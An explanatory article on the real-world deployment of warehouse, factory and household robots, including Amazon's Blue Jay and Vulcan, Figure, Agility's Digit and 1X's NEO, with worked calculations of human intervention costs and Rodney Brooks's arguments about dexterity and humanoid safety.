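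In October 2025 Amazon introduced another robot, Blue Jay, which coordinates several arms hanging from the ceiling. Amazon shelved it in January and moved its staff to other work, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Shelves Blue Jay Warehouse Robot Months After Its Debut* (2026). *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), Amazon's own announcement, now carries a note that the company no longer uses the robot but will keep using the technology behind it. Amazon dropped Blue Jay within months even though the robot worked in a fixed setting with trained staff and the company had more warehouse robots than almost any other.

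Smaller companies have also moved into paid work. Sereact, a robotics company, began using two-armed robots to sort returned clothes for the fashion retailer Zalando in Germany and Poland (Popa, 2026, *Sereact’s two-armed robots start sorting Zalando returns in Europe*). Sereact's chief executive calls returns the hardest manipulation problem in fashion logistics. The launch shows that a customer found the robots worth using, but it gives little information about their speed or how often people help them.

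### What it costs to help a robot

Suppose a robot makes 100 picks an hour and needs a person's help with 5% of them. If each fix takes two minutes, the robot needs ten minutes of help an hour, so one person could look after six robots. If it needed help with 0.5% of its picks, one person could look after 60.

It is useful to compare this with the same person doing the picking. If a fraction f of picks need a fix and each fix takes two minutes, an hour of the person's time supports

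60 / (2 × f) = 30 / f

picks, however fast each robot works. The table compares robots at several failure rates with a person who picks 400 items an hour by hand.

| Picks that need a person | Fixes an hour for each robot | Robots one person can serve | Picks per hour of the person's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 1.5 | 150 |
| 7.5% | 7.5 | 4 | 400 |
| 5% | 5 | 6 | 600 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 60 | 6,000 |

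At a 20% failure rate, the person would get more done without the robots. The break-even failure rate is 7.5%, before counting the cost of the robots, so a robot that succeeds more than 92.5% of the time can save labour. Shortening the fixes helps as much as reducing failures. If each fix took 30 seconds, the break-even failure rate would be 30%. Failures that the robot corrects itself don't need a person, so the 9.3% of Vulcan's stows that were unsuccessful matter less than the 3.8% of items it dropped.

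The table is slightly optimistic, because failures don't come at regular intervals. Suppose one person looks after six robots, each of which fails at random every 12 minutes on average, and fixes vary in length but average two minutes. Some robots will have to wait while the person fixes another, so each would run about 73% of the time, compared with 86% if somebody were always free.

How much labor Amazon's stowing robots save depends heavily on how long it takes a person to put away each item they drop. Three robots, fed by one person, stow 672 items an hour, 2.8 times what a person stows by hand. Together they also drop about 30 items an hour. If each dropped item took two minutes to retrieve and put away, that would need a second full-time person, and output would fall to about 340 items per hour of human work, only 1.4 times the manual rate. If each took 20 seconds, output would be about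 580.

A robot with a high success rate can still be too slow to compete with people. *From Pixels to Shelf* (2025) describes a supermarket robot that put items on shelves with a success rate of 98.3%, much better than Vulcan's, but took 68 seconds per item. People were about ten times faster. The researchers divided 1,000 by the annual cost times the seconds per item, so a higher score means more work for the money. People scored 2.18, the autonomous robot 0.75, and a remotely operated robot 0.24. At its current cost, the autonomous robot would have to work about three times faster to match people. Remote operation scored lowest because the shop had to pay for both the robot and its operator.

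In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks expects the same calculation to decide the future of robotaxis. He names the rate of human intervention as the key measure for self-driving cars because it will determine whether they make money. But a taxi company also has to pay for its worst failures, and fixing other problems quickly does not make up for a death.

Warehouse workers bear some of the burden of keeping robots running. *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the business professor Brad Greenwood, who points out that older automation mostly kept machines away from people. Amazon's robots work close to people and can set the pace of their work.

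### Humanoids in factories, warehouses and homes

Humanoid robots are shaped roughly like people. Rethink Robotics, which Brooks founded, delivered thousands of Baxter and Sawyer robots to factories between 2012 and 2018. They had arms and a screen for a face, but they had no legs and stood in one place. One Sawyer in Oregon ran for 35,236 hours, about four years of continuous work, before its owner shut it down in late 2025. Brooks says nobody else has deployed humanoids at scale to do real work. His claim depends on counting Baxter and Sawyer as humanoids. Without them, the remaining humanoid deployments are far smaller.

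One of the best documented moves from demonstration to paid work is by the company Figure, whose two-legged robots loaded sheet-metal parts for welding at BMW's factory in South Carolina. In November 2025 Figure reported that they had loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours over 11 months, or about 72 an hour. Figure described ten-hour weekday shifts, but 1,250 hours would fill only about half the weekdays in that period. In spring 2025 BMW had confirmed to Fortune that the work was real, but said that a single robot was working at a time, whereas Figure's chief executive had spoken of a fleet.

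The logistics company GXO pays Agility Robotics to use its two-legged robot, Digit, in a Georgia warehouse under a contract announced in June 2024. Digit moves plastic boxes called totes. Agility reported that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes by November 2025. That averages about 270 per weekday since the announcement, or roughly one every two minutes over an eight-hour shift. A person could carry them much faster. Agility's total doesn't show how many robots shared the work or how often people stepped in.

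Robots for homes depend much more on remote operators. The company 1X began taking orders in October 2025 for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid, and planned for its staff to guide the robot through chores it could not do. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried one, a person remotely operated it for every task. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that every plan he knew of for humanoids in customers' homes relied on such operators. He complained that makers showed videos of robots handling objects by themselves but used remote operators to demonstrate the same skills in person.

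Production targets have been a poor guide to deliveries. Elon Musk told Tesla's staff in March 2025 that the company aimed to build about 5,000 of its Optimus humanoids that year. In January 2026 he told investors that Optimus was still at the research stage and was not doing a material amount of work in Tesla's factories. Brooks cites another chief executive who expected humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030, or about 13 million robots. Amazon took about 13 years after buying Kiva to reach a million robots, although its machines were simpler than humanoids and it did not have to persuade outside customers to buy them.

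Some people in the industry are more cautious than its publicity. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said in late 2025 that the company was still working out how to make a humanoid do useful work. Tye Brady, the chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, called humanoids "technology for technology's sake", according to SpaceDaily. He thinks engineers should start with the problem and choose the robot's form to suit it. Brady has an interest in this argument because Amazon has spent years building other kinds of robot, but Amazon is also the kind of customer that humanoid makers need.

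### Brooks on hands and falls

Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* gives his reasons. Makers such as Figure and Tesla hope robots will learn to use their hands from enough video of people using theirs, much as language models learned from text. Brooks replies that earlier successes of this kind depended on careful preparation of the data. Speech recognition, for example, starts from sound already divided into frequency bands, using methods that came partly from the telephone industry. Nobody has developed comparable ways to record, store and replay touch.

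Brooks thinks touch is indispensable to many skills. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors sensitive to light pressure, around 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment by the Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, although she could see as well as before. Brooks also argues that robots are learning the wrong thing. They learn a policy, which maps what the robot senses now to what it does next, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

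The developers' best reply is that similar doubts about language proved wrong. Sceptics once thought that a machine could not master language without experience of the things words refer to. One of Brooks's readers raised this point, but conceded that nobody has as much data on dexterity as the internet provides on language. Figure argues that humanoids have a special advantage because they see and move much as people do, so they can learn from ordinary video of people. Broader training has already cut the failures of some laboratory robots by two thirds. Many useful jobs also need little sense of touch. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, points out that a robot can fold towels using cameras, simple pinching grips and a precision of one to three centimetres.

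That is a good reason to expect humanoids to become useful before they become dexterous, and Brooks himself says that deployed dexterity may improve markedly by 2036. It is a weaker reply to his prediction, which compares robots with human hands. He suggests testing whether a robot can reach into a bag without looking, recognise the objects by feel and pull out the right one. If a robot trained only on video did this reliably, that would be strong evidence against him. Vulcan is evidence for his view in one respect, since it relies on force sensors to judge how much room is left in a bin. But it nearly matches people's speed with a metal plank and two small conveyor belts in place of fingers, so some work that people do with their hands doesn't need a humanlike hand.

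Brooks also objects that large walking robots are dangerous to people nearby. They use powerful motors to keep their balance, and in a fall those motors can swing a metal leg into someone. Small humanoids seem safe, but doubling every dimension makes a robot eight times as heavy, and Brooks estimates that it needs eight times the energy to move in the same way. A fall releases 16 times the energy, because the weight also drops from twice the height. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot, and he predicts that walking humanoids will remain unsafe at close range unless someone invents a new kind of mechanism.

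Agility currently keeps people away from its Digit robot for safety. Somebody who appeared to be writing for the company replied to Brooks that Digit works in an enclosed cell, as many industrial robots do, and that a 24-month plan to let it out among factory workers was "a conservative timeline", which would mean about autumn 2027. The enclosure makes Digit safe enough to use today, but it removes much of the reason for giving it legs, which was to let it work in spaces designed for people.

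### When a demonstration is a better guide

A short demonstration is more informative when errors do little harm, because a robot can be useful with a higher error rate, which takes fewer trials to verify. If a picking robot is worth using as long as it needs help with fewer than 7.5% of its picks, 39 picks in a row without help would show with 95% confidence that it meets that standard. At 100 picks an hour, that takes less than half an hour, while showing that a car rarely kills anyone takes hundreds of millions of miles. The picking test is useful only if the buyer chooses the items and counts every attempt, and it would still miss rare but expensive failures such as damaged goods.

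Fast retries help for a similar reason, provided the audience sees them. A video of a robot dropping a shirt and picking it up again is better evidence than a perfect take, because the robot's ability to recover determines how often a person has to intervene. An uncut hour of work would show both the failures and the recoveries.

When a robot will work in a fixed setting, the buyer can hold the demonstration there. Amazon could test Vulcan on the same shelves, bands and products it would handle in regular use, but Amazon still had to learn from live orders which requests to screen out. A household robot would have to work in a different kitchen in every home.

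A person nearby can deal with a robot's remaining failures, so a seller should report how often that person stepped in and for how long. *‘I do want a robot to lift my dad’* (Shao, 2026) reports that Brady would like a robot that could help his 85-year-old father into bed. A warehouse worker can pick up what a robot drops, but a frail man can't rescue himself if a robot drops him, and the robot can't try again. Jonathan Hurst of Agility, whose company already has robots in paid work, thinks robots that do household chores are still 20 to 30 years away.
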